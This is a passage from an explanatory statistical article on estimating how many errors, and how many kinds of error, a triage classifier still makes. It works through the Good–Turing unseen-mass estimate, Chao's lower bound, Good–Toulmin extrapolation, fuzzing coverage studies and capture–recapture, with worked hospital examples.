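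A ratio of four from a guided search doesn't prove that the classifier is overconfident. Bennette and colleagues prove that an expected ratio above one implies overconfidence if the checks are random, but they say that this doesn't hold for a guided search. A triage classifier that is perfectly calibrated at 99% could, as in the earlier example, make all 6,000 of its errors on patients with the same unusual presentation. A search that went straight to those patients would find 100 times the predicted number of errors. The high ratio would show that the errors share a recognisable pattern that the confidence scores don't reflect. The cat-and-dog result fits this explanation, since that classifier showed very little overconfidence overall and many of the errors were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds.

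The fall in the ratio between 20 and 50 checks also doesn't show that few errors remain. The search checks its most promising images first, so its find rate will drop even if the model has many other errors that this measure of fragility doesn't detect.

### Dividing the budget

A search can use every check both to find errors and to estimate their rate. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) describes DeepEST, an algorithm that uses each result to decide where failures are likely, and corrects for the uneven selection when it estimates accuracy. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 selection methods, including DeepEST, on 17 models that classify computer code. Measures of the model's uncertainty worked best for finding failures early, while measures of how unusual an input was for the model were more reliable for estimating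 accuracy. The statistical sampling methods didn't systematically sacrifice one aim for the other. But these models were wrong on between 1% and 58% of their inputs, so 200 checks usually found plenty of errors. When errors are so rare that a sample may contain none, the bound on their rate depends on how many checks went to inputs nobody suspected.

The hospital would probably do better to split its checks into 1,000 guided and 2,000 random ones, with both numbers fixed beforehand. The physicians can choose the guided cases however they like, without recording any selection chances. The random cases must be drawn from all the confident predictions, and nobody may swap one for a more interesting case. If the random checks reveal no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.15%, or 900 errors a year, compared with 600 if all 3,000 checks were random. Estimates of how many kinds of error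 remain should also come from the random checks, because they depend on how often each kind recurs, which a guided search distorts.

If the hospital intends to repair the classifier, it should do the guided checks first. With the error rates assumed earlier, 1,000 checks in the suspicious group would find about 100 errors, while 1,000 random checks would find six. Suppose engineers use those 100 errors to remove all 3,000 of the group's errors without causing new ones. The 2,000 random checks of the repaired classifier would then find about two errors, which gives an upper bound of about 1,900 errors a year. If the hospital had instead made all 3,000 checks at random on the original classifier, it would have found about 18 errors, and the upper bound would have been about 5,300 errors a year.

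## How likely is the next error to be of a kind nobody has seen?

Suppose the hospital makes all 3,000 checks at random and finds 40 errors, which the physicians sort into 15 kinds. Three kinds account for 25 of the errors, another three appear twice each, and nine appear once. Even if engineers repaired all 15 kinds, the classifier would still make errors of the kinds the checks missed. The share of confident predictions with such errors is called the unseen mass, and the physicians can estimate it without having seen any of these errors.

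The method comes from wartime codebreaking. *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (McAllester and Schapire, 2000) retells the story from I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing. Users of the German navy's Enigma cipher machine picked three-letter sequences from a book that listed them in random order. They tended to reuse entries, such as one at the top of a page where the binding had creased. Turing wanted to know how likely the current entry was to have come up before. Good published the analysis in 1953.

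### Leaving out one check at a time

The physicians can't see their next check in advance, but they can set aside one of the 3,000 and pretend that it is the next. Did the other 2,999 include its kind? If the prediction was right, or the error was of a kind that turned up more than once, the answer is yes. It is no only for the nine errors whose kind turned up once. Repeating this for every check gives nine surprises in 3,000, so

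unseen mass ≈ f1/n = 9/3,000 = 0.3%,

where f1 is the number of kinds found exactly once. That is about 1,800 errors a year, out of an estimated 8,000 in all. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, derives the formula in this way.

The algebra shows what the estimate is an estimate of. If a kind of error has rate p_i, the probability that it turns up exactly once in n checks is n × p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the average value of f1/n:

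Σ p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n−1).

Each term is the probability that n − 1 checks miss the kind and the next one finds it. So on average, f1/n equals the unseen mass after n − 1 checks, which is slightly more than the unseen mass after n checks. McAllester and Schapire show that the difference is the expected total rate of the kinds seen once, divided by n. For the hospital, the difference is less than one error a year.

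The derivation requires independent random checks and a fixed rule for deciding when two errors are of the same kind. It holds for any number of kinds, however common or rare each one is.

The next error has a 22.5% chance of being of a new kind, which is the nine divided by the 40 errors rather than by the 3,000 checks. The physicians can expect to make about 333 more checks before they find a new kind, which would take about 28 hours at five minutes a check.

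### How accurate the estimate is

The typical size of the chance error follows from a formula in Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*. With f2 as the number of kinds found exactly twice, the mean squared error is about

[2 × f2/n + (f1/n) × (1 − f1/n)] / n.

With f1 = 9 and f2 = 3, the standard error is 0.13 percentage points, so the estimate is 1,800 errors a year, plus or minus about 770. For the 40 errors alone, the same formula gives the 22.5% estimate a standard error of about nine percentage points.

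Guarantees that hold for every possible population are much weaker. *Nonparametric Estimation of the Probability of Discovering a New Species* (Clayton and Frees, 1986) cites a 1968 result by Robbins. If a search makes one extra check and uses all n + 1 checks to estimate the unseen mass after the first n, the expected squared error is less than 1/(n + 1). For 3,000 checks, that allows a typical error of 1.8 percentage points, six times the estimate. Rajaraman and colleagues narrowed the worst case to between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, and *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) proved that it is about 0.608/n, which still allows a typical error of 1.4 points. Another estimator can't do much better, because Rajaraman and colleagues also show that every estimator has a worst case of at least 0.25/n, which is a typical error of 0.9 points.

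These worst cases are very different from the hospital's checks. Skorski's has about 3,500 equally common kinds for a sample of 3,000, whereas nearly 99% of the hospital's checks have the same result, a correct prediction. Since f1 + 2 × f2 can't exceed the number of errors found, Rajaraman and colleagues' formula can't give a typical error above √40/3,000, or 0.21 percentage points, however the 40 errors divide into kinds.

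Good–Turing can be improved on somewhat in ordinary cases. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on* (2024) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and selects candidate formulas, to find estimators with about 80% of Good–Turing's mean squared error. That would reduce the hospital's margin from about 770 errors a year to 690. According to *Admissibility of Estimators of the Probability of Unobserved Outcomes* (Cohen and Sackrowitz, 1990), if the number of kinds has a known limit, some other estimator is never worse than Good–Turing and sometimes better. No such estimator exists if the number of kinds can be infinite.

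Estimates of this type can have an average error of nearly zero, but Starr (1979), in *Linear Estimation of the Probability of Discovering a New Species*, found that they may be strongly negatively correlated with the quantity they are meant to predict. Suppose the classifier has 300 undiscovered kinds of error, each with two errors a year. Each new kind the search finds raises the estimate but reduces the number of errors a year from undiscovered kinds. If a lucky search finds five kinds, once each, 590 such errors remain and the estimate is 1,000. If an unlucky search finds only one, 598 remain and the estimate is 200.

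### A guaranteed upper bound

McAllester and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the unseen mass is at most

f1/n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n).

The constants come from three steps, two of which add √2 each and the third √3, for a total of 4.56. Dividing the permitted failure probability among the three steps turns 1/δ into 3/δ, and for a 95% bound ln(3/0.05) is 4.09. With 3,000 checks, the margin is therefore 16.8 percentage points, and the bound is about 17%, or 103,000 errors a year. The paper's more general bound, which limits how far the estimate can be off in either direction, has a margin of 132 points here, so it doesn't exclude any possible rate.

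The hospital can already get a much tighter bound from its total error rate, because errors of undiscovered kinds can't outnumber all errors. Finding 40 errors in 3,000 checks gives a 95% upper bound of 1.7% on the total rate, or about 10,400 errors a year. If the proportions in the sample stayed the same, McAllester and Schapire's bound would become the tighter of the two only after about 770,000 checks, more than the number of confident predictions in a year. Their bound matters mainly because it holds for any population and shrinks as n grows.

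Splitting the sample gives a tighter guarantee. The physicians list the kinds of error found in the first 1,500 checks, then count how many of the last 1,500 reveal a kind not on the list. With the pattern of repeats in this example, they should expect about six. Clopper and Pearson's method turns six in 1,500 into an upper bound of 0.79%, or about 4,700 errors a year. This bound also holds for the full sample, because further checks cannot increase the unseen mass. The hospital has to fix the split beforehand, and the physicians have to apply the same sorting rule to both halves.

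### When the checks find no errors

If 3,000 checks find no errors, f1 is zero and so is the estimate. The formula for the estimate's typical error also gives zero, as does the usual margin of error.

Because f1, the number of kinds of error seen exactly once, is a whole number, the smallest estimate above zero is 1/3,000, or 200 errors a year. Suppose the true figure is 20 errors a year, all of different kinds. About 90% of searches will find none of them and give an estimate of zero, while most of the rest will give 200. These estimates average about 20, but no single search can give an estimate close to that. If a search finds no errors, every kind is still undiscovered, so the unseen mass equals the error rate. The rule of three limits that rate, with 95% confidence, to 0.1%, or 600 errors a year.

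The estimate can also be zero after a search that found many errors. If all 40 errors belonged to kinds that turned up at least twice, f1/n would be zero, although rarer kinds might well exist.

### Counting behaviours instead of errors

Software testers often search for errors and find none. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds automatically generated inputs to another program to see whether any of them crash it. Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that decodes images. None of the 973 million inputs it tried caused a crash.

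Böhme's solution is to count species of program behavior. AFL records the path each input follows through the program's code, and each combination of a path and whether the program crashed counts as one species. An input that reveals a new crash therefore also reveals a new species, so a new species is at least as likely as a new crash. New paths are common enough to count. After 12 hours, 447 species had turned up exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated probability of a new species was 7 in a million. After 24 hours, 95 species had turned up exactly once in 124.8 million inputs, and the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

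The Good–Turing estimate works well as a measure of progress. AFL's display shows the time since the last new path, which can make progress look slower or faster than it is. After 12 hours, it showed 18 minutes, although the estimate implied a new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours, the last new path was 31 seconds old, but the expected wait for another had risen to 15 minutes.

The figure of 95/n is less impressive as a limit on the risk of a crash. If AFL's inputs had been independent random draws, the rule of three would have limited the crash rate to 3/n, and 95/n is about 32 times as high. f1/n is lower than 3/n only when fewer than three behaviours have turned up exactly once, and even then it is an estimate, not a 95% bound. So counting behaviours would not improve the hospital's bound after 3,000 clean checks. It could help more with the unchecked predictions, because a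 computer can record how the classifier behaves on all 600,000 of them without a physician, but this would work only if an undiscovered error always came with an undiscovered behaviour.

### Does a new error need a new behaviour?

For a neural network, the answer depends on what counts as a behaviour. If a behaviour is a path through the code, a standard network has only one, because it performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every input. f1 is then zero after two inputs, whatever the error rate. If a behaviour is instead the exact pattern of which of the network's thousands of artificial neurons respond to an input, almost every input might produce a new one, and the chance of a new behaviour would be near 100%. Coarser groupings of these patterns give answers in between, and the mathematics doesn't determine which grouping is right.

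No grouping can fully solve the problem, because a labeling error, unlike a crash, depends on facts outside the computer. In triage, two patients with identical records produce identical activity in the classifier, even if only one of them is in danger.

Suppose a classifier has learned only colour, so it processes a white dog just as it processes a white cat and confidently labels both as cats. It is given 1,500 black animals and 1,500 white ones, and 15 of the white ones are dogs. It shows two behaviours, each seen 1,500 times, so the estimated chance of a new one is zero. But it still makes 15 errors, all from a behaviour already seen, because it doesn't respond differently to the dogs.

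Systems that act in steps, such as AI agents, can take different paths to an answer, for instance by calling different tools. But an agent can reach a wrong answer through the same sequence of calls as a right one, so a lack of unfamiliar behaviours doesn't limit how many errors remain, even though an unfamiliar behaviour may be a good reason to check a prediction.

### Searches that follow up their finds

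The estimate also fails if searchers look for more examples of the kinds of error they have already found. Suppose the physicians search the records for a second example each time they find a new kind of error. If they always succeed, no kind has turned up exactly once, so the estimated unseen mass is zero, even though they have learned nothing about the kinds they haven't found.

Fuzzers do something similar by design. AFL keeps any input that reaches new code as a *seed* and generates further inputs by altering its seeds, so each discovery changes which inputs it tries next. In Böhme's libjpeg-turbo test, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes. A formula that extrapolates from the rare finds predicted 71.7% after fifteen minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to AFL's adaptive sampling.

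*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes two corrections that Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz proposed in 2021. The "reset" estimator counts only the elements of code that appeared once since the fuzzer added its latest seeds. The "mean local" estimator makes a separate Good–Turing estimate for the inputs generated from each seed, then averages these estimates, weighting each by how likely the fuzzer is to pick that seed next.

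Lee and Böhme tested both on eight widely used programs, with 20 runs of 24 hours on each. They compared the estimates with how often later inputs in the same run reached new code. The reset estimates were about 2,600 times too low and the mean local estimates about 70 times too high, averaged on a logarithmic scale. An overestimate is safer, but one 70 times too high is little help in deciding when to stop.

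### Finds that come in bundles

In the hospital's example, each error belongs to exactly one kind, but a run of a program usually covers many pieces of code. If f1 counts pieces of code, f1/n estimates the average number of new pieces in the next run, which can be far higher than the probability of finding at least one.

Lee and Böhme illustrate this with an imaginary program in which the 100th run enters a long stretch of code for the first time. The number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and f1/n from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. Their correction, adapted from a method by Ma and Chao, counts the runs that contain at least one piece seen exactly once, instead of the pieces themselves. In the example, this count rises from two to three, and the estimate from 0.02 to 0.03.

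To test the correction, they turned off the fuzzer's guidance, so that the inputs were independent, and ran the fuzzer on the same eight programs. After each n runs, they counted how many of the next n covered new code. In one test of the font library FreeType, 425 pieces of code had been covered exactly once after 24 hours, but by only 59 runs. Of the next n runs, 58 covered new code. Across the eight programs, the correction typically reduced the error to about a fifth of its uncorrected size.

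The difference between the corrected and uncorrected estimates can determine when testing stops. For the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell to 1 in 10,000 after about five and a half hours. The corrected estimate fell to that level 20 minutes later. The uncorrected estimate was still above it after 24 hours in all 20 repetitions.

Lee and Böhme also ran the fuzzer on four programs with bugs it could find within a day, and compared the estimates with the actual chance of finding a new bug. Even the estimates corrected for double counting were roughly 40 to 350 times too high, because they were still based on new behaviours rather than errors, and most code reached for the first time contains no bug.

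The hospital needs the same correction if its physicians give each error several labels, such as "infant", "fever" and "incomplete record". An error with three labels that appear nowhere else should count once. Checking ten predictions for each of 300 patients can instead make the estimate too low. If one patient's condition produces the same error ten times, that kind no longer counts towards f1, although only one patient had it. The hospital can correct this by leaving out one patient at a time and counting the patients who had a kind of error found in nobody else. That count divided by 300 estimates the chance that the next patient will reveal a new kind.

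### What counts as the same kind?

The 0.3% depends heavily on how the physicians sorted the 40 errors. If they had treated every error as its own kind, f1 would be 40 and the unseen mass would be 1.33%, the whole error rate. If they had used only two broad kinds, "too urgent" and "not urgent enough", f1 would almost certainly be zero.

Small disagreements matter too, because the estimate rests on nine errors. If a second physician decides that two of the nine share a cause, f1 falls to seven and the estimate drops from 1,800 errors a year to 1,400. Splitting a kind that turned up twice raises the estimate by 400. The oracle's false alarms also tend to be counted among the nine, since a correct prediction that a physician wrongly flags may resemble no real error. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about three false alarms in 3,000 checks, which could make up a third of f1.

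Some sets of errors have no natural division into kinds. Suppose the classifier misjudges a child with asthma, an adult with asthma and an adult with another lung disease. The first two errors resemble each other, as do the last two, but the first and third may have little in common. The physicians could count the three errors as one kind, two kinds or three, so the number of kinds found only once could be zero, one or three.

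Yi (2026), in *Good—Turing for neighborhoods*, replaces kinds with a rule for which observations count as similar. The rule need not divide them into separate groups, so the middle error can resemble both of the others. Yi estimates the probability that the next observation will be similar to something seen exactly k times. The method again leaves out one observation at a time and checks whether it is similar to something seen exactly k times in the rest.

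For the hospital with k = 1, the estimate depends heavily on which errors the rule counts as similar. If an error is similar only to others of its own kind, the estimated chance that the next check resembles something seen exactly once is 2 × f2/n = 0.2%, or 1,200 errors a year. If all errors count as similar to one another, the same sample gives 1.33%, or 8,000 errors a year.

Yi proves that, apart from a constant factor, the worst-case error grows no faster with overlapping similarity rules than with ordinary kinds. The guarantee is loose for a sample of this size. With k = 1 and 3,000 checks, it allows a typical error of up to 8.9 percentage points. It also covers the probability of landing near something already seen, not the unseen mass. Yi mentions 2022 work by Maurer on a closer match to the unseen mass, the probability that the next observation is far from everything in the sample.

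For that question, the physicians can still leave out one check at a time and count the errors that resemble no other error found. None of the three lung patients would count, because each resembles at least one of the others. But the physicians must choose the similarity rule before they read the errors, as Yi's guarantee also requires. Otherwise they could lower the estimate just by finding something the nine isolated errors have in common. If the purpose is repair, a sensible rule is to treat two errors as similar when engineers would expect one fix to remove both.

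## How many kinds of error are still undiscovered?

In the running example, 3,000 random checks found 40 errors of 15 kinds, and the Good–Turing estimate for errors from undiscovered kinds was about 1,800 a year. Those errors could come from nine kinds with 200 errors each, or from 1,800 kinds with one error each. Engineers who have to find and repair the errors need to know which is closer to the truth.

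Finding the same kind of error more than once helps to tell the two apart, but no pattern of repeats can rule out very rare kinds. Suppose the classifier has a million further kinds of error with a combined rate of 1 in 100,000. A search with 3,000 checks would have a 97% chance of missing all of them, and its results would then be the same as if those kinds didn't exist. The same is true of a billion kinds with the same combined rate.

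### Why the data set no upper limit

Mao and Lindsay (2007) turn this argument into a theorem in *Estimating the number of classes*. They assume that each kind of error turns up a random number of times, with an average that can differ from kind to kind in any way. A valid 95% upper limit on the number of kinds must then be infinite much of the time. By their formula, the limit is infinite in at least 81% of searches if a search finds a quarter of all kinds on average, and in at least about 60% if it finds half.

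A sample can support a lower limit on the number of kinds of error, but not a useful upper one. A change in the population too small for any sample to reveal can raise the number of kinds without limit. Such a change can't greatly lower the number, because a population with far fewer kinds would produce visibly different data. Mao and Lindsay quote I. J. Good as holding the same view, on the grounds that there may nearly always be a great many extremely rare species.

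An upper limit on the number of undiscovered kinds requires a further assumption, usually that every kind occurs at some minimum rate. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) explains that the total cannot be estimated without such a minimum. The hospital has one if it counts only the kinds that occur among this year's 600,000 predictions, because each of those kinds accounts for at least one error. The split-sample method in the last section limited the errors from undiscovered kinds to about 4,700, so this year's records can contain at most about 4,700 undiscovered kinds. This limit does not cover other kinds that might occur with next year's patients.

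### Chao's lower bound

In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao proposed estimating a lower bound instead of the total. Let λ be the number of times that a search of this size finds a given kind on average. For rare kinds, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each outcome:

- e^(−λ) that the search misses the kind;
- λe^(−λ) that it finds the kind once;
- λ²e^(−λ)/2 that it finds the kind twice.

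Suppose for a moment that all the rare kinds have the same λ, and let f0 be the number that the search missed. Then f1/f0 should be about λ, and so should 2 × f2/f1. Setting the two equal gives

f0 = f1²/(2 × f2).

In practice, λ varies from kind to kind. The kinds that a search misses tend to be rarer than the ones it finds once, so their average λ is lower. As a result, f1/f0 is smaller than 2 × f2/f1, and f0 is larger than the formula gives. The formula is therefore a lower bound on average, though a single estimate can exceed the true number by chance.

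With f1 = 9 and f2 = 3, the estimated total is

15 + 9²/(2 × 3) = 28.5 kinds.

The result depends heavily on f2, which is often a very small number. If f2 happens to be low, the estimate shoots up, and if it is zero the formula fails. A bias-corrected form avoids both problems:

kinds seen + f1 × (f1 − 1)/(2 × (f2 + 1)) = 15 + 72/8 = 24 kinds.

Like the Good–Turing estimate, both figures depend on how the physicians sorted the errors. Splitting one of the pairs into two kinds raises the corrected estimate from 24 to 34, and merging two of the kinds found once lowers it to 18.

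Mao and Lindsay show that Chao's formula is the first in a series of lower bounds, each using more of the counts than the one before. They applied the series to 2,586 fragments of genetic code from 1,825 genes, of which 1,434 appeared once and 253 twice. Chao's formula gives about 5,900 genes in all, and the next bound, which also uses the genes found three and four times, gives about 7,400. The later bounds are closer to the truth on average but vary more from sample to sample. A cautious 95% lower limit for the same data is about 4,400 genes.

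### A thousand rare kinds

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 kinds of error, each with a rate of 1 in a million. Its total error rate is 0.1%, or 600 errors a year. In 3,000 random checks, the physicians would find about three errors, almost certainly of three different kinds. With f1 = 3 and f2 = 0, the corrected estimate is

3 + (3 × 2)/2 = 6 kinds.

The physicians might wrongly conclude that they had found half of the kinds. If engineers repaired all three kinds, the classifier would still make about 598 errors a year, and another 3,000 checks would probably turn up about three more. Finding half of the thousand kinds would take about 693,000 checks.

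All these kinds are equally common, which is the best case for Chao's formula, but it still fails because the sample contains no repeats. When every error found is of a different kind, the corrected estimate can't exceed the number of errors plus the number of pairs among them. That limit is six kinds for three errors and 820 for 40. With 100,000 checks, the physicians would find about 95 kinds, around five of them twice, and the estimate would average close to 1,000.

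The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass is still correct, at 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The hospital would know that nearly all of its errors were of undiscovered kinds, but not how many kinds there were.

### Predicting the next finds

*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes how much a search could discover from how much it will discover. Data can answer the second question much better, because kinds too rare to appear in the first sample will mostly not appear in the next one either.

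Orlitsky and colleagues retell where the question came from. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and Toulmin published a simple formula in 1956. If the new sample is t times as large as the old one, the expected number of new kinds is

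f1 × t − f2 × t² + f3 × t³ − …

For Corbet, t was 1, and the sum 118 − 74 + 44 − … comes to 75 species.

The formula follows from the Poisson probabilities. The chance that the first search misses a kind and the second finds it is e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−tλ)). Expanding the bracket in powers of λ and summing over all kinds gives a series in the expected values of f1, f2, f3 and so on, with alternating signs. The first term, f1 × t, is the number of new kinds the physicians would find if the Good–Turing rate stayed constant. The later terms account for the rate falling as fewer undiscovered kinds remain.

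Suppose the hospital's three common kinds turned up 6, 8 and 11 times. The formula then predicts 3.7 new kinds in the next 1,500 checks and 5 in the next 3,000. Under the variance bound in Orlitsky and colleagues' paper, the typical error in the second prediction is at most about 4.5 kinds. In the example with a thousand rare kinds, the formula correctly predicts three new kinds in another 3,000 checks.

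Beyond t = 1 the formula breaks down. For 6,000 more checks (t = 2), it gives

18 − 12 − 64 − 256 + 2,048 = 1,734 new kinds,

although the physicians would expect only about 80 errors in total. Nearly all of this figure comes from the kind that turned up 11 times, which has no real bearing on what is still undiscovered. Efron and Thisted proposed a remedy in 1976, which multiplies the later terms by weights that shrink towards zero. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that this works and found better weights. For the hospital, theirs predict about eight new kinds in the next 6,000 checks.

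They also proved a limit on how far ahead any such method can estimate. From n samples, one can estimate how many new kinds will appear in roughly n × log n further samples, and no method can do substantially better for every population. The theorem does not specify the constant, so it gives only an order of magnitude. Here n is the 40 errors rather than the 3,000 checks, because only errors have kinds. The natural logarithm of 40 is 3.7, which suggests that the physicians can estimate what they would find in a few times as many checks as they have already made. The year's unchecked predictions are 199 times as many as the checked ones. To bring the whole year within range, the physicians would need to have found about 1,000 of its 8,000 errors, which would take some 75,000 checks.

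Predictions beyond this range need an assumption about the shape of the rare end. Eriksson follows earlier work in assuming a power law, under which the number of kinds found grows as a fixed power of the sample size. The prediction is then

kinds seen × [(1 + t)^α − 1],

and Eriksson estimates α as f1 divided by the number of kinds seen. For the hospital, α is 9/15 = 0.6, and the formula predicts about 345 more kinds in the rest of the year. A Bayesian method builds in a similar assumption through its prior. The one that Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014), in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*, study gives stable predictions at any distance, but its prior takes the number of kinds to be infinite, so it can't be used to ask how many there are.

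### Tests against known totals

These estimators can be tried out in software testing, because a small program has a known number of parts that inputs can reach. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues ran a fuzzer on five small programs until it stopped reaching new blocks of code, and repeated each run more than 990 times. They then compared the final count with the predictions that seven estimators, including three versions of Chao's, would have made during the run.

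Early in the runs, every estimator was too low. The estimates overshot as the fuzzer approached the true total, then settled, after which all but one of the methods were within 15% of the truth on average. In two of the programs, the fuzzer got stuck at an obstacle while the number of inputs grew ten- or a hundredfold. The estimates stayed steady and too low during that time, so a steady estimate isn't necessarily close to the truth.

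They also ran the fuzzer for a week on six real programs whose totals nobody knows. The table gives averages over 30 runs and uses the uncorrected form of Chao's estimate.

| Program | Blocks found after a day | Chao's estimate of the total after a day | Blocks found after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,836 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
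| jasper | 3,959 | 4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 3,105 | 3,056 |

In five of the six programs, the fuzzer found more blocks within the week than the total estimated after a day. Liyanage and colleagues call these estimates "false peaks", a mountaineering term for an apparent summit with a higher one behind it. The estimates were correct as lower bounds and would have misled only someone who took 486 out of 486 to mean that the search was complete.

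The fuzzer's guided search could be part of the trouble. To remove this effect, Liyanage and colleagues drew independent random samples from the frequencies they had recorded over the week, which also meant they knew the true total. The estimates were still almost uninformative about the total until the sample was within about a factor of ten of the size needed to find everything, at which point they became accurate to within 3%. Guidance therefore can't be the whole explanation, and random checks by physicians would have the same problem.

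Guidance does matter for predicting future finds. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues divided a fuzzer's record into stretches, shuffled the order within each stretch to imitate an unguided search, and estimated the discovery rate from the shuffled record. The rates fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, and the researchers extended that line to predict future rates. On four of five programs, their prediction error was at least ten times smaller than that of a standard formula that ignores guidance.

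Two later papers propose more demanding tests but contain no results, because both are registered reports, which set out a method before the experiment. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) plan to generate 100 programs of about 100,000 lines each, built so that the reachable parts are known. They also plan to group the same fuzzing records into longer or shorter time intervals, which shouldn't change a reliable estimate. They cite a 2024 study of a related problem in which the choice of interval did change the estimates.

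Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, will test a proposed stopping rule: once f1 falls to f2, the estimates are reliable and f1 is an upper limit on the number of undiscovered kinds. The rule has been proved for the case where all kinds are equally common. But suppose the classifier with a thousand rare kinds also has 40 common ones, each turning up three times on average in 3,000 checks. Then f1 and f2 are both about 9 on average, so the upper limit would be about nine undiscovered kinds when there are actually about 999. The rule can work only if real programs seldom have so many rare kinds, and the planned experiment should show whether that is true.

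### Counting what language models do

*Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (Żatuchin, 2026) applied Chao's formula to the brands that language models mention, not to their errors. Żatuchin, who runs a company that sells such audits, asked six systems 50 buying questions, 15 times each. For Sonar, the only system that searched the web, the median ratio of brands seen to Chao's estimate of the total was 1.00, which suggests a complete list. But for 32 of the 50 questions, at least one brand appeared in only one of the 15 answers.

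This is partly due to the formula. For 12 questions, exactly one brand had appeared once (f1 = 1) and none had appeared twice (f2 = 0). The term f1 × (f1 − 1)/2 is then zero, so the formula adds nothing for unseen brands, even though a brand seen only once suggests that there are others. Żatuchin therefore treats the estimate as a lower bound and does not use it to decide when to stop.

The audit also shows that data cleaning can easily distort the count. The original procedure discarded most single-word names that appeared only once in the pooled answers to a question. When Żatuchin had a language model reconsider every candidate name, the median number of brands per question for Mistral's system rose from 31 to 40.5. A hospital that dismissed one-off errors as noise would lose the same kind of evidence, because every estimate in this section depends mainly on f1.

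For actual failures of language models, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, suggest that the number of kinds grows very slowly. Within a fixed use, such as reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction, they suppose that T observed failures reveal at most

A + σ × ln T

kinds, up to some ceiling, where A and σ are constants for that use. They call this an empirical postulate and not a theorem. If the number of kinds follows this curve closely, new ones soon become very expensive to find. With σ = 1.85, the value they use for planning, five more kinds would take about 15 times as many failures, and ten more would take about 220 times as many.

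The evidence for the postulate is thin. It comes from three published lists of error types, with roughly 8 to 20 categories drawn from between 10,000 and 300,000 failures. Each list gives only its final count, so we can't tell how the number of categories grew as more failures were examined. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge this and say that nobody has yet published that growth curve for any such list. Researchers also chose the categories, and people who write a list for others to use have good reason to keep it short, however many failures they have.

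They also consider a power law, and the choice of curve greatly changes the forecast. Doubling a list of 17 kinds drawn from 10,000 failures would take 10,000 times as many failures under the logarithmic curve, but only four times as many under a power law with an exponent of 0.5. At the hospital, a logarithmic curve that matches the 15 kinds and the current rate of discovery predicts about 48 new kinds in the rest of the year, compared with 345 from the power law.

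The physicians could find out which curve fits better by continuing to check at random and tracking f1, the number of kinds found exactly once. As the sample grows, f1 stays constant under logarithmic growth but keeps rising under a power law, because there it remains a constant share of the kinds seen. After 12,000 checks, f1 would still be about 9 on the logarithmic curve but about 21 under the power law, a difference that chance would seldom produce.

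## What does the overlap between independent searchers show?

A single search shows how often each kind of error turned up. If two people search separately, the hospital can also see how many kinds they both found. A larger overlap between their lists suggests that fewer kinds are left to find. Ecologists use a similar method, capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark.

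### From the overlap to a total

Suppose two physicians each spend a month looking for the triage classifier's errors. Each decides where to look, and they don't compare notes. The first finds A = 26 kinds of error, the second finds B = 22, and m = 12 kinds are on both lists.

The second physician therefore found 12 of the first one's 26 kinds, or 46%. If the second physician was just as likely to find any other kind, the 22 kinds are also about 46% of the unknown total, N. Setting B/N equal to m/A gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

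N = A × B / m = 26 × 22 / 12 ≈ 48 kinds.

The two lists together contain 26 + 22 − 12 = 36 kinds, so about 12 would still be undiscovered.

The formula fails if the lists have nothing in common, and it tends to be too high when the overlap is small. Chapman's version corrects for this:

N = (A + 1)(B + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 ≈ 47 kinds.

The usual standard error is about six kinds, so the 95% interval runs from the 36 kinds already known to about 59. A hospital with this result might think it had found three-quarters of the kinds.

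### Two hundred kinds that both searchers miss

Suppose the classifier actually has 240 kinds of error. Forty are easy to find, and the first physician has a 60% chance of finding each one, while the second has a 50% chance. The other 200 are hard to find, and each physician has a 1% chance of finding any given one.

On average, the first physician finds 24 easy kinds and two hard ones, and the second finds 20 easy kinds and two hard ones. They find 12 of the same easy kinds and almost never find the same hard one. The lists therefore have 26 and 22 kinds with 12 in common, as before, but 204 kinds are undiscovered instead of 12.

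The physicians never communicated, and one physician's finding a particular kind of error had no effect on whether the other found it. Their lists overlapped so much because both found the easy kinds and missed the hard ones. They couldn't have detected this from the three counts, because 48 equally findable kinds would produce the same counts on average.

If a and b are the two searchers' chances of finding a given kind, the estimate is usually close to

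N × (average of a) × (average of b) / (average of a × b),

with the averages taken over all the kinds. This equals N when a and b are uncorrelated. It is too low when the kinds that are easy for one searcher also tend to be easy for the other, which is what happens with unequal findability.

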